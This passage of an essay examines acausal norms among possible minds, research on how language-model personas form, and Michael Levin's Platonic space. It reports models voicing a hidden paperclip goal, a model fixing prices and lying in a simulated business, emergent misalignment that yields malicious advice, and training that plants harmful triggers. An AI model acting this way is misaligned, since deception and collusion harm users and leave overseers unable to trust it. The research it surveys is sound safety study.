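They choose P if they add their values and Q if they multiply them, as in the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Under the adding rule, South can get its favourite plan, R, by rewriting itself to have preferences a hundred times stronger. This doesn't change the choice under the multiplying rule, because all three products grow by the same factor. Critch mentions both rules and the danger of partners who exaggerate their preferences. He also cites Scott Garrabrant's observation that adding is more like having no boundary and multiplying is more like having one.

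This is a good reason to think that some rules about boundaries have to come before any merger, but a weaker reason to think that the boundaries would last. Two companies need contract law to merge, but afterwards there is only one company, and the law that protected each from the other no longer applies. The rules for a merger also don't have to protect anyone who isn't a party to it.

Wei Dai raised another problem, which Critch's reply doesn't address. He thinks our civilisation is at high risk of losing control of AI, and he sees no reason to consider us unusual. If so, most parties to the acausal economy might be AIs that other civilisations built by accident and that don't share their makers' goals. Critch predicts norms by asking what a very broad range of parties would accept, so his predictions depend on which parties it includes. Machines that want only paperclips might still agree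 not to rob one another, since they need secure supplies. But they might extend the agreement only to agents with something to offer, and a commenter asked Critch why aliens would bother to respect us when humans can contribute so little.

### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on the universal prior led her to think about simulators, gave Critch's post a surprisingly favourable review. She agrees that agents would mostly reason about one another rather than run simulations, and that they should consider the acausal economy as a whole, but she disagrees with Critch about what they would find.

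She argues that human moral philosophy is biased by human nature and by conditions on Earth, while norms shared across many universes may depend on facts we know nothing about. For all we know, most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals, the shape of a nautilus shell, and have a norm against them that we break without thinking about it. She finds it somewhat plausible that boundaries will be important, but says that Critch has produced few convincing mathematical models to support the idea.

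She also questions whether an AI that follows acausal norms would treat humans well. The usual reason to be kind to others is that they may be kind in return, but this reason is weak for an agent that others can't threaten. It is also unclear who would qualify for this kindness. Humans may not be advanced enough, or their treatment of animals may already have marked them as defectors, whom others would be free to defect against.

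Kosoy is far from convinced that theorems about provability are the right model for any of this, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results far beyond simple games. She still expects mathematicians to find some other way to justify superrationality, Hofstadter's idea that agents who think alike can rely on each other's choices.

Her example of the spirals shows that, from Earth, Critch's method can discover only the norms that follow from facts every civilisation knows, and those may be a small part of all the norms. But the practical risk is low, because the values he recommends include honesty, nonviolence and mercy, which most people have other reasons to favour.

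### Nesov's jungle

Vladimir Nesov replied to Critch's claim that acausal norms are more normal than acausal trades. He accepted that civilisations could work out such norms, but thought the norms would not help people building AI now. His comment mixes arguments with imagery, often in the same sentence.

It begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Nesov describes this as superintelligent simulacra "clawing their way into the world through bounded simulators". The simulators are predictive models with limited computing power, such as language models, and the simulacra are characters or processes they portray. Part of this can be taken literally. If engineers let a character portrayed by one model help to design the next, the character's choices may affect what the next model portrays, and after several rounds a poor imitation of a brilliant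 engineer might become a good one. Physical computers would carry out every step. The word "clawing" is figurative and suggests a mind that already existed and was trying to get in, but Nesov gives no argument for that.

He then writes that building language models is consent. This is a very compressed argument against Critch's norm that outsiders should ask before sending copies of themselves. People who build and switch on a machine that can portray almost any mind have arguably already consented. If so, even outsiders who follow the norm could come in, and it would not protect us.

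Nesov adds that, because we can't interpret the models, we are "signing demonic contracts without reading them". But this weakens his own argument. A patient who signs a form in a language she doesn't know has not really agreed to the operation, and a surgeon who respected boundaries would explain it to her first. Also, the handful of companies that build the largest models can't consent for everybody else. Visitors who took Critch's norm seriously would therefore still have to wait, unless the norm accepts consent this careless.

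He also complains that people lack the prudence to attract only those "Others" who respect boundaries. Put plainly, this means that developers have too little control over which characters their models portray, which may well be true and which researchers can test. The idea that people can attract the attention of minds no model is portraying is again a metaphor.

The best argument in the comment is about timing. An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can gain by changing course alone, and norms can maintain one after all the parties have thought them through. Nesov denies that the years before the singularity, the point at which AI development outruns human understanding, are an equilibrium. Traders at an exchange may deal honestly with one another because they will all be back tomorrow, but a newcomer who signs whatever he is given on his first day may be ruined, and the traders'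 good relations won't protect him. This argument is sound whether or not there is a jungle, and it applies just as well to people and the AI systems they are building.

Nesov mentions Platonism only after this, and he introduces it as a "frame" in which humanity is breaching the boundary of its own realm and entering the acausal primordial jungle. He says that parts of the jungle may be in equilibrium with one another, but that we are too unprepared for their norms to affect how our realm settles down. He ends with an image of "the foolish explorers it consumes". The comment began with simulacra forcing their way into our world, but it ends with people walking into theirs. Both pictures describe the same event, somebody building and running a model, so it is hard to take either as a report of minds moving from one place to another.

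Critch agreed with Nesov that existing norms are unlikely to matter. He pointed out that his post had already expressed doubt that AI systems would discover and obey acausal norms on their own. But he accepted Nesov's conclusion only in the sense that ordinary people will quite probably destroy themselves with AI soon. He restated the forecast without the jungle, which shows that it depends little on that idea.

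### Dependence, influence and contracts

In another LessWrong discussion, someone asked whether any trade is purely causal. A woman puts a coin into a vending machine because she predicts that a drink will come out, and the owner installed the machine because he predicted that people would buy from it, so each relied on reasoning about the other. In reply, Nesov described physical causality as acausal dependence that occurs naturally between things that interact, much as a physical calculator captures something of abstract arithmetic. He therefore regretted the word "acausal", which defines the general phenomenon by leaving out its most useful special case. But he thought it too early to change the term while a clearer formulation "remains elusive".

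On this view, physical causes and mathematical computations don't belong to separate realms, and a mind affects our world wherever something here depends on what that mind would decide. The view is elegant, but physical causes have features that this general kind of dependence lacks. A radio signal takes time to arrive and a metal box can block it, while nothing can delay or block the agreement between two calculators working on the same sum. A theory that treats the signal as a special case of the agreement would have to explain why the signal is delayed, and Nesov doesn't claim to have such a theory.

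In another discussion he said that a computation's result is the same whoever runs it, and that people's reasons for running it determine only whether it has any influence in a given situation.

This distinction makes the jungle of hypothetical minds much less threatening. What such a mind would decide doesn't depend on us, but it can affect our world only if someone here runs it or works out what it would do. On this account, it can't enter on its own. People would still have reason to be careful, because they can run a computation without knowing what it will do, as when someone opens a malicious email attachment.

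Nesov uses the same distinction to explain how large agents could cooperate without modelling each other in detail. They rely on what he calls a contract, a small computation that both parties allow to control some of their behaviour, whatever its output turns out to be. The contract uses updateless choice to determine what each party should do in each situation. Two fishing nations, for example, might agree to set their catches by a published formula. Each can then work out what the other ought to catch without studying the other's politics. Nesov's own examples are laws, social norms and moral principles, each of which controls a narrow part of many people's behaviour.

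Nations that can talk to each other can write the formula down. Nesov thinks agents out of contact could probably still find shared contracts by looking for the simple procedures that any such agent would come across. They would follow a mixture of many contracts. He concedes this is difficult in practice, because a contract has to account for the situations of all its possible followers in enough detail to be useful, and each follower has to be able to work out what the contract recommends.

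The person Nesov was talking to asked how anyone could know that some giant, messy agent would keep to the contract instead of laughing at people who waste resources on it. In acausal dealings, unlike ordinary ones, you can't check what the other side has proposed before you do your part. Nesov answered that your part is to follow the contract, not to find out whether others do. Any judgement about who complies has to be built into the contract and based on general facts, such as how many agents of a certain type there are, rather than on the details of your own case.

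His critic gave an example in which civilisation has split into regions that can never communicate. You learn that in one of them an Omega will give $1,000,000 to charity if you burn $1,000, and only $1,000 if you don't. If you value the charity's money as much as your own, burning the $1,000 is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of the large donation by slightly more than one in a thousand. Nesov agreed that you should burn the money. He said that if you really know about this Omega, that knowledge serves as the contract, and he admitted that the idea of contracts adds little here. But the example assumes you already have the knowledge that would be hardest to get. His critic had noted that you would first need good reason to believe that Omega will do what it is said to do, perhaps from its reputation, but its reputation can't reach you from a region that was cut off before you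 were born.

The critic also suggested a more limited arrangement. Large agents are too complicated to predict, but some of them were once small. You might be able to see that a small agent has committed itself to returning favours. You could then do it a favour and rely on it to check that you did once it has grown. This seems a more promising basis for trust, largely because it gives you ordinary evidence about your partner.

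Nesov's own distinction supports his critic. A contract has the same content for everyone, but whether a distant agent gives the contract any control depends on that agent's reasons, which the content does not determine. Someone deciding whether to make a sacrifice needs to know about those reasons, because they determine how large the dependence is in acausal trade calculations.

### Guessing what everyone would guess

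In early 2026, Critch's *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* proposed a method for working out shared norms, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people coordinate when they can't communicate. In Critch's example, two friends have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but the phone and internet networks fail before they can choose a time and place. Each has to go where the other will expect her to go, and Critch guesses that most readers will choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. If ten strangers have to join the meeting under the same conditions, he thinks everyone should become more confident about the tower, because individual quirks matter less in a larger group. That confidence makes each person more willing to go, which gives the others another reason to go.

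Critch then imagines asking every plausible kind of civilisation a moral question, to which each must answer "good" or "bad" while trying to give the most common answer. His main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument for "bad" is short. Anything that makes plans, whether a cell, a family or a whole civilisation, needs some resources it can count on. A case for "good" requires contrived circumstances. Every civilisation can see this imbalance and expect the others to see it, so he concludes that they would converge on "bad".

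The method partly addresses Kosoy's worry about human biases, since it excludes norms that depend on one species' biology or history. But Critch gives an example in which it could fail. Suppose 10% of civilisations would say "good" for a simple reason, 20% would say "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% would say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We would guess "bad" and might well be wrong.

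Critch also insists that recognising an answer is different from obeying it. His conclusion is about what civilisations would say in a hypothetical game, and a civilisation could know that "stealing is bad" would win and still steal. One commenter on the post argued that the most easily guessed answer to "Should you follow your own moral sense or the cosmic consensus?" is to follow your own, and asked why he should want to behave as the consensus recommends. Critch's general answer is that an agent known to follow simple, widely accepted norms will find more partners, which is a good reason to follow them among agents who can observe you.

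Another commenter wrote that he routinely terminates his AI coding assistants and takes back their resources, and that a civilisation of countless agents all serving one goal might do the same and never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch questioned whether an assistant whose output is constantly taken should count as a separate agent. He also explained that he had chosen "stealing" when looking for an English word for taking things across a boundary. That explanation partly answers the suspicion that he picked a question that happens to interest humans. It does less to show that a civilisation without internal boundaries would care about them, which raises Wei Dai's question about mergers again.

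The most relevant objection for acausal norms concerns stealing from civilisations with which we have no causal contact. Critch's argument depends on useful norms helping civilisations grow larger. Civilisations that let their members rob one another may have collapsed, but none has shrunk because it wronged someone it could not reach. The commenter who raised the case thought one might hope that habits learned among neighbours would carry over to strangers in other universes. Someone else replied that people will eventually adopt a notion of causation based on computation, much like Nesov's, under which such strangers would not be a special case. That reply leaves open whether this attitude helps civilisations survive and grow more than others.

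### A coalition that decides what is real

A stronger version of the idea appeared on 29 January 2026 in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue between Vals and davidad. The researcher davidad directs an AI safety programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. He says Critch's views on acausal matters are the closest to his own, but he makes larger claims than Critch about what exists.

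In davidad's view, every logically consistent world exists. He believes this because he thinks it best explains several puzzles, including why there is something rather than nothing. He derives each world's measure, or how much it counts, from simulation. A world has more measure if minds in other worlds choose to simulate it, especially if those worlds have high measure themselves. He compares this to early web search, in which a page ranked highly if highly ranked pages linked to it, and groups of websites linked to one another to raise their rankings. The minds that choose what to simulate form coalitions, and he holds that the ethical ways of living are the ones favoured by the largest coalition.

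This would give the relevance claim an unusually strong foundation, since good behaviour would make one's own world more real. But such a rule doesn't always determine the weights. Suppose there are four worlds, where A and B simulate only each other, and C and D simulate only each other. If each world's weight comes from the world that simulates it, then A and B must have equal weights, and so must C and D. The rule allows A and B to have 45% each and C and D 5% each, but it also allows the reverse, so it doesn't determine which coalition has more weight. Davidad expects simulation to be much more widespread than this, and if every world is connected to every other through some chain of simulations, a system this small has only one solution. That solution depends on how much effort each world devotes to simulating each of the others, which nobody knows.

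Davidad is far more hopeful than Nesov about what acausal contact would bring. He argues that coercion doesn't work between worlds because "one cannot send an invasion force acausally". He concludes that the largest coalition must offer terms that benefit everyone, and that its values must be fairly easy to guess. He thinks these values involve letting diverse minds flourish and learn from one another, and he expects AI systems that reflect on their own values to move towards them.

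As davidad says, no army can cross between worlds, but Nesov and Christiano were worried that people would run the invading minds themselves. Someone who builds a machine without knowing what it will do can be harmed by it even if nobody coerces her. Nesov and davidad have similar pictures of reality but expect opposite things from it, so the picture alone can't justify either alarm or hope. A commenter on the dialogue called davidad's theory "only a promissory note", and asked how robustly anyone could define the largest coalition and whether its aims would be compatible with human flourishing in the near term. Part of davidad's optimism comes instead from his impression that recent language models already have a fairly good grasp of human values.

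## What language models show about predicted minds, 2022 to 2026

Although minds in other mathematical structures can't be observed, anyone with access to a language model can study the characters it portrays. Experiments can test where a character's traits come from and what makes one character replace another, which is the testable part of the claim that hypothetical minds are entering the physical world.

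### The predictor and its characters

To build a language model, engineers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. The trained network can then write by repeatedly predicting a piece of text and adding it to what came before. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that such a system is a simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. According to the essay, theorists had been wrongly placing these systems in older categories: agents, which pursue a goal without further instructions; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions.

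Janus compared the network to the laws of physics. When one student passes an exam and another fails, both obey the same physical laws, but we attribute the results to the students, not to physics. Similarly, one network can write a tyrant's speech and his victim's reply without having either character's goals, and both characters may disappear when the scene changes.

Chatbots go through a second stage of training, called post-training, in which developers adjust the replies of one character, usually called the Assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a network learns to portray many characters in the first stage, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines such a character, or persona, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A network that infers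 these can predict the speaker's text more accurately. On this view, the Assistant combines many speakers.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how such a character can acquire a goal. They asked Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, what made it different from other assistants, and started its reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. A machine that turns everything into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, so the training text already contained a famous AI that fit the opening words. A goal that nobody had written about would have been better evidence that a hypothetical mind had entered the physical world.

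### How a character could outthink its authors

A novelist can say that her heroine is a chess champion, but she can't write the winning moves unless she can find them. A language model can portray someone cleverer than the people who wrote its training text only if the network can work out the clever move and the preceding text makes that move likely. An excellent predictor will predict blunders if the text describes a beginner's game.

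Training on human text doesn't necessarily limit a network to human ability. Suppose a textbook prints 8,051 followed by its prime factors. The author chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy, but someone predicting the text sees only the product and has to factor it. Predicting a text can therefore be harder than writing it. A network also trains on the work of more authors than anyone could read, so one character can combine a chemist's knowledge with a lawyer's. Janus thought the regularities in all the text set the limit, not the ability of its most capable author. If all the authors make the same mistake, however, a network that predicts their text accurately will repeat it.

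Reinforcement learning removes that restriction. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs of an unproved theorem, and a checking program accepts three. Training on those three can make the network better at finding proofs unlike any that people have written. After many rounds, its mathematician character might surpass every mathematician in the training text. That ability would have come from the network's own attempts and the checker's results, so we would not need to suppose that a superior mind had entered the physical world.

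Goal-directed behaviour also has several ordinary explanations. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked to run a simulated business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The instruction, stories about ruthless merchants, and rewards for completing earlier tasks could all have contributed. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such behaviour comes entirely from the Assistant character. They discuss the possibility that the Assistant is a mask worn by a monster with its own purposes. Even if that were right, training could have produced the monster, so its existence would not show that it came from anywhere else.

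### A narrow lesson and a broad villain

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with computer code, paired with answers containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

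Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on correct advice did not produce it. When they asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

They also looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder to break down the network's activity into about 2.1 million features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of possible activity. They then tested 1,000 features that had become more active after the bad training by strengthening each one in the original model. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary documents on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening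 it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the badly trained models suppressed their misbehaviour.

Marks and colleagues explain the effect by asking what sort of person would give the answers in the training data. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so training on such answers strengthens malicious characters. If the request explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answer doesn't suggest malice, and training on it doesn't produce the broad effect. They compare training on these requested answers to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

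A reinforcement learning experiment comes closest to suggesting that a mind was let in. Wang and colleagues trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, with a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. A score is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer, yet the model became broadly misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". If each score carried one bit, 1,000 scores would carry at most 1,000 bits, equivalent to 125 typed characters, which is too few to describe a villain from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training may have drawn on a representation already in the model.

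The villain was also easy to remove. After the model had been trained on insecure code, training it on just 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The scores and the 120 examples seem to have switched the network between characters it could already portray, but this doesn't explain how it became able to portray a villain.

### Where the villain came from

Researchers can follow a trait through training with a technique called persona vectors. They have a model write some text as an evil character and some as a harmless one, average the network's internal activity over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction that represents the trait. Adding it to the network's activity makes new text more evil, and subtracting it makes the text less evil. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a plain-language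 description of the trait is enough to start the procedure.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied this method to 17 published snapshots of OLMo-3, taken at different stages of its training. They looked for four traits: evil, flattery, rudeness and humour. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of the first training stage, and the traits may have started to form even earlier, because the method works only once a network can write coherently. Vectors from early snapshots still worked on the finished chatbot. Evil reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. They attribute this order to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text, as one would expect if the network learned the traits from that text.

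In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the kind of text responsible. They studied four models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. In Google's Gemma 3, strengthening a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. They then searched a million web pages for those that most activated the harmful features. Those they found included fiction and role-play about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

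When Vetter and colleagues trained models on tidied versions of these pages, however, they did not get a coherent villain. At most 4.58% of answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers, which another model wrote using the pages as inspiration, made up to 10.42% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, with fewer than a tenth incoherent. Under the same training settings, questions and answers based on random pages made 3.96% of answers misaligned. The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but so did the format or the phrasing. One explanation they offer is that the new training attaches an existing villain to the Assistant's role.

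Their search shows only that certain pages activate the features, and they don't know whether the models trained on those pages. Marks and colleagues cite a more direct test, a 2026 experiment in which Tice and colleagues changed the text before training. Adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the first training stage produced a worse assistant, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs produced a better one. This is good evidence that stories about AIs help shape the AIs' characters.

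Two other findings suggest that the characters a model can portray exist in the network before anyone brings them out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a set of questions before harmful training could predict how well or badly it would answer them afterwards. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the Assistant to one direction in the network's activity and finds that some natural conversations can move a model away from it. A user may therefore meet a different character even though nobody trained the model to portray it.

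### Traits that researchers made up

*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test, because the researchers invented the traits. In one set of stories, helpful people suddenly start talking about bees whenever someone tells them not to do something. In another, dismissive people talk about crows instead. After training on both, the Assistant tended to talk about bees. The researchers chose silly habits so they could be confident that any habit the Assistant picked up came from the stories.

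They tested a more dangerous habit with 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of these, a helpful adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. GPT-4.1 trained on the full set gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. When all 6,000 stories were harmless, the rate after an insult was 0.9%. The test conversations covered situations that weren't in the stories, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than just a set of sentences.

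The Assistant even picked up preferences that no character had stated. In another 4,000 stories, an adviser helps competently with spreadsheets while her body language suggests she dislikes the work. A model trained on them became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks when offered an alternative. Throughout, the Assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it, including people affiliated with elite universities.

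These results are hard to explain as the arrival of an independent mind, which would have no reason to talk about bees just because a researcher had written about them. A believer in all possible minds can reply that one of them is a helpful assistant who talks about bees, and that the stories selected it. The same reply would work for an assistant who talks about crows or has any other habit, so it doesn't predict which habit will appear. "Selection" may also be the wrong word. *Story Imprinting* notes that its findings may conflict with the persona selection model because its stories contain only human characters. The original training text also probably contained no one with this habit, so training on the stories seems to have built a new combination of traits.

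### What an arrival would look like

An observation could favour the entry claim only if a character had details that nothing in its physical history could explain. As Moravec's library illustrates, picking one mind out of all possible minds takes a great deal of information. A language model can get this information from its training text, its rewards, its design, the user's prompt and the random choices made during training and writing. If researchers had complete records of all these sources and still found a character with far more specific detail than the sources could supply, that detail would need another explanation.

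| Test | If training produced the character | If the character came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Remove everything about villains from the training text and reward only good conduct | Villains become rarer or cruder | The same detailed villain still appears |
| Train two networks on unrelated text with different rewards | They share only what their tasks, designs and texts have in common | They share arbitrary details, such as the same unheard-of name and life story |
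| Change an invented habit in the stories | The character's habit changes too | The character keeps its own habit |

The last test resembles the bees and crows experiment, and its result favoured training. Vetter and colleagues lacked the computing power for an experiment like the first, but they cite work by Tice and colleagues and others that filtered the training text to make models better behaved. In the second experiment, similarity between networks would not be enough on its own. Two networks that both factor 8,051 into 83 and 97 agree because the problem has one answer, and two networks might both develop deceptive characters because careless graders give deception high scores.

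The right-hand column describes a strong version of the entry claim, in which possible minds somehow influence which characters appear. A more cautious platonist holds only that every program exists before anyone runs it, and that training finds one of them. This view is compatible with every possible result in the table, so experiments can't count for or against it. It also adds no warnings to those in the left-hand column. If a villainous character appears, both sides should examine the data and the rewards.

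### Prediction and the invasion from the future

Characters can spread from one model to the next through people. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes a hypothetical model that finds an excellent way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs. The next model trains on that text, which strengthens whatever produced the explanation. A memorable character could spread in the same way. This would be a second way to take Nesov's clawing simulacra literally, and every step involves ordinary writing, reading and training.

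The philosopher Nick Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by artificial intelligence. One recent essay on AI risk calls the invader Pythia and explains how it could act without time travel. Agents choose actions by predicting their consequences, so a possible future can influence the present through a prediction. For example, someone who expects to regret eating a second packet of crisps puts it out of reach. The essay argues that the systems best at predicting and gaining power will outcompete the rest, until only the pursuit of power is left. But a prediction can have this influence even if it is false. A forecast of rain makes people carry umbrellas even if the day turns out dry, so the cause is the forecast and the data behind it, not the rain. Whether competition will favour power-seeking machines is a serious question about the present and its likely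 consequences.

### Newcomb's problem for machines

A machine would make sacrifices for distant or merely possible minds only if it reasoned about acausal dependence and acted on its conclusions. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions to test how language models reason about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions have answers that all decision theorists would accept, such as what a particular theory recommends in a given case. In others, the model must choose what to do in a case where theorists disagree. The models' choices varied a good deal, but models that did better on the first kind of question tended to favour evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about the world and recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

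That pattern does not show that better reasoning leads to one-boxing. The training text includes decades of argument about Newcomb's problem, much of it by people who favor one-boxing, and more capable models may reproduce those arguments more faithfully. The answers also come from the Assistant, so they may depend on how developers trained that character. The models Oesterheld and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and newer ones may answer differently.

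One-boxing also doesn't reveal which theory a model is following. Timeless agents take both boxes from the predictor who looks only at people's foreheads, but an evidential reasoner who can't see her own forehead might take one, because that choice suggests she has the red dot that goes with a full box. And a questionnaire can't show what a model would do when its choice has consequences.

Language models make one old thought experiment practical, because engineers can run two copies of the same network and have them play the prisoner's dilemma. The copies may still choose differently, since models usually write with some randomness. Suppose a copy assigns equal probability to its network cooperating 90% of the time and 10% of the time, and the random choices in the two copies are independent. If it cooperates, the chance that the other copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If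 it defects, the chance is 18%. The dependence is the difference, 0.64. If cooperating means giving up 1 unit so that the partner gains 2, and the partner certainly exists, the earlier break-even formula gives an expected gain of 2 × 0.64 − 1, or 0.28 units.

If the copy already knew that its network cooperates exactly 90% of the time, it would learn nothing more about the other copy's choice from its own. The dependence by this measure would then be zero, as it is for the calculators on Mars and Venus once the observer has done the sum. Cooperation between copies is worth testing because they may soon work together on real tasks. But cooperation would not show that a model gives any weight to minds that nobody is running, since the other copy is a physical process on a computer.

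## Michael Levin's Platonic space of minds, 2025 to 2026

No character in the experiments on language models needed an origin outside its training. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, thinks he sees signs of an outside origin in small clumps of living cells. In *Ingressing Minds*, a preprint first posted in February 2025, Levin proposes that a non-physical space contains patterns, that some of these patterns are minds, and that they act on the physical world through bodies and machines. He calls this ingression. His argument doesn't involve decision theory or acausal trade, and most platonists would deny that abstract objects can act on the physical world.

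### From prime numbers to minds

In his seventeen-minute talk *Platonic Space*, Levin separates the parts of his argument that he considers settled from those he offers as hypotheses.

1. There are specific mathematical facts, such as the value of *e* (about 2.718) or of Feigenbaum's constant (about 4.669), a ratio that recurs in many systems as they go from regular to chaotic behaviour.
2. Nobody chooses these facts. A mathematician can choose her starting assumptions, but then she has to accept the value of *e* that follows from them.
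3. Some of these facts explain things in nature. Certain cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and the explanation eventually mentions prime numbers.
4. Nothing physical could change the facts in return. Resetting every physical constant at the Big Bang would leave *e* as it was.
5. Influence therefore runs from mathematics to the physical world and not back.

Levin concludes that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is "dead on arrival".

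Levin is more cautious about the rest. He assumes that the patterns form an ordered space, in which understanding one helps a researcher find the next, but says he can't prove it. He then suggests that mathematics may describe only the simplest patterns, and that others might change, pursue goals and more closely resemble what behavioural science studies. He calls this an empirical claim. Everything he says about minds depends on it, but the five steps don't support it, because the existence of patterns such as prime numbers doesn't imply that the space also contains patterns with goals.

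If the hypothesis is right, a body resembles a simple computer terminal that displays work done on a distant server. Levin thinks that we are the patterns rather than the bodies, and that consciousness may be the view from the Platonic space into the physical world. *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness* adds that one body may host huge numbers of simple patterns but perhaps only one on the human scale. On this view, robots and AI systems are interfaces too. Levin also asks why the patterns are so "eager to come through", which he considers a much harder question.

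Chess casts some doubt on the settled part. People invented the game, yet nobody chose the fact that a king and two knights can't force checkmate against a lone king. Players had to discover it, and no change to the physical constants would alter it. A platonist can answer that chess existed in the abstract before anyone played it. But someone who thinks people made up the rules can explain equally well why their consequences are beyond anyone's control.

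Many physicalists would also reject Levin's description of their view. They hold that every concrete thing, including every mind, is physical, which doesn't require physics to explain the value of *e*.

### Cicadas and prime numbers

The cicadas are Levin's clearest example of a mathematical fact that affects living things. Philosophers know the case from Alan Baker's 2005 argument that numbers exist. The insects spend years underground and then emerge together to breed. Suppose a predator's population also peaks at regular intervals, and both cycles start in the same year. The table shows how many emergences it takes for the cicadas to meet another peak, so a 1 means they meet one every time.

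| Cicadas' cycle | Predator peaks every 2 years | Every 3 years | Every 4 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 15 years | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 years | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 17 years | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 18 years | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

No other cycle in the table does better than 17 years against any of the predators. A prime number shares no factor above 1 with any smaller number, so a prime cycle coincides with every shorter cycle as rarely as possible. Cicadas with other cycles would lose more insects to predators, and over many generations the 17-year cicadas would replace them. Biologists disagree about whether predators with such cycles ever existed, and some think that prime cycles instead kept different groups of cicadas from interbreeding. Either way, the explanation uses a theorem about primes. Baker argued that we should believe in the objects our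 best scientific explanations need, and that these include numbers.

The usual reply is that the numbers only represent physical facts. If someone lays 17-inch rods end to end beside a row of 4-inch rods, the joints first line up after 68 inches. That is a fact about lengths, and the corresponding fact about years protects the insects. The cicada's cycle needs to share no factor with the predators' cycles, but it doesn't have to be prime. A 49-year cicada would do as well as a 17-year one against all four predators in the table, because 49, which is 7 × 7, shares no factor with 2, 3, 4 or 5.

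Baker's defenders can answer that rods settle one pair of cycles at a time, while the theorem explains why prime cycles do well in general, including ones nobody has checked. This generality is a real advantage in an explanation, but it is still open whether it is a reason to believe in numbers. A nominalist can say that the general fact is also about durations and that arithmetic is the most convenient way to state it.

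Levin's position requires more than Baker's argument, which concludes that numbers exist but not that they cause anything. In the predator explanation, the 16-year cicadas died out because animals ate them. If Baker is right, numbers are part of the best account of why this happened, but the theorem did not act on the insects.

### What Levin means by a cause

Levin replies that by "cause" he doesn't mean a push, and he gives two definitions. Under the one he prefers, A causes B if A is the most insightful explanation of why B happened rather than something else. He accepts that this makes causation depend on who is asking, and considers that an advantage. Under the other, which he takes from Judea Pearl, A causes B if changing A would have changed B. Levin thinks the patterns meet both definitions.

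Suppose a caretaker tries to set out 17 chairs in several equal rows, with more than one chair in each. She fails, and the most insightful explanation is that 17 is prime. By Levin's preferred definition of cause, the primeness of 17 caused her failure. A physicalist can accept this and still believe that only the caretaker moved the chairs, because under this definition the claim means only that arithmetic explains the failure.

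Pearl's test is harder for Levin to use because it involves working out what would happen if someone set A to a different value, and nobody can make 17 divisible by 3. Levin's own argument relies on this impossibility, since he infers that mathematics is independent of physics because nothing could alter it. To apply the test, he has to suppose something impossible, as decision theorists do when they ask what would follow if a computation had a different output. Neither he nor they have an accepted method for answering such questions.

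Levin also appeals to software, where engineers routinely say that an algorithm, which isn't physical, controls how electrons flow. But the electrons respond to charges stored in a memory chip, and an algorithm that nobody has loaded controls nothing. Engineers talk about the algorithm because it describes what all the machines that run it have in common.

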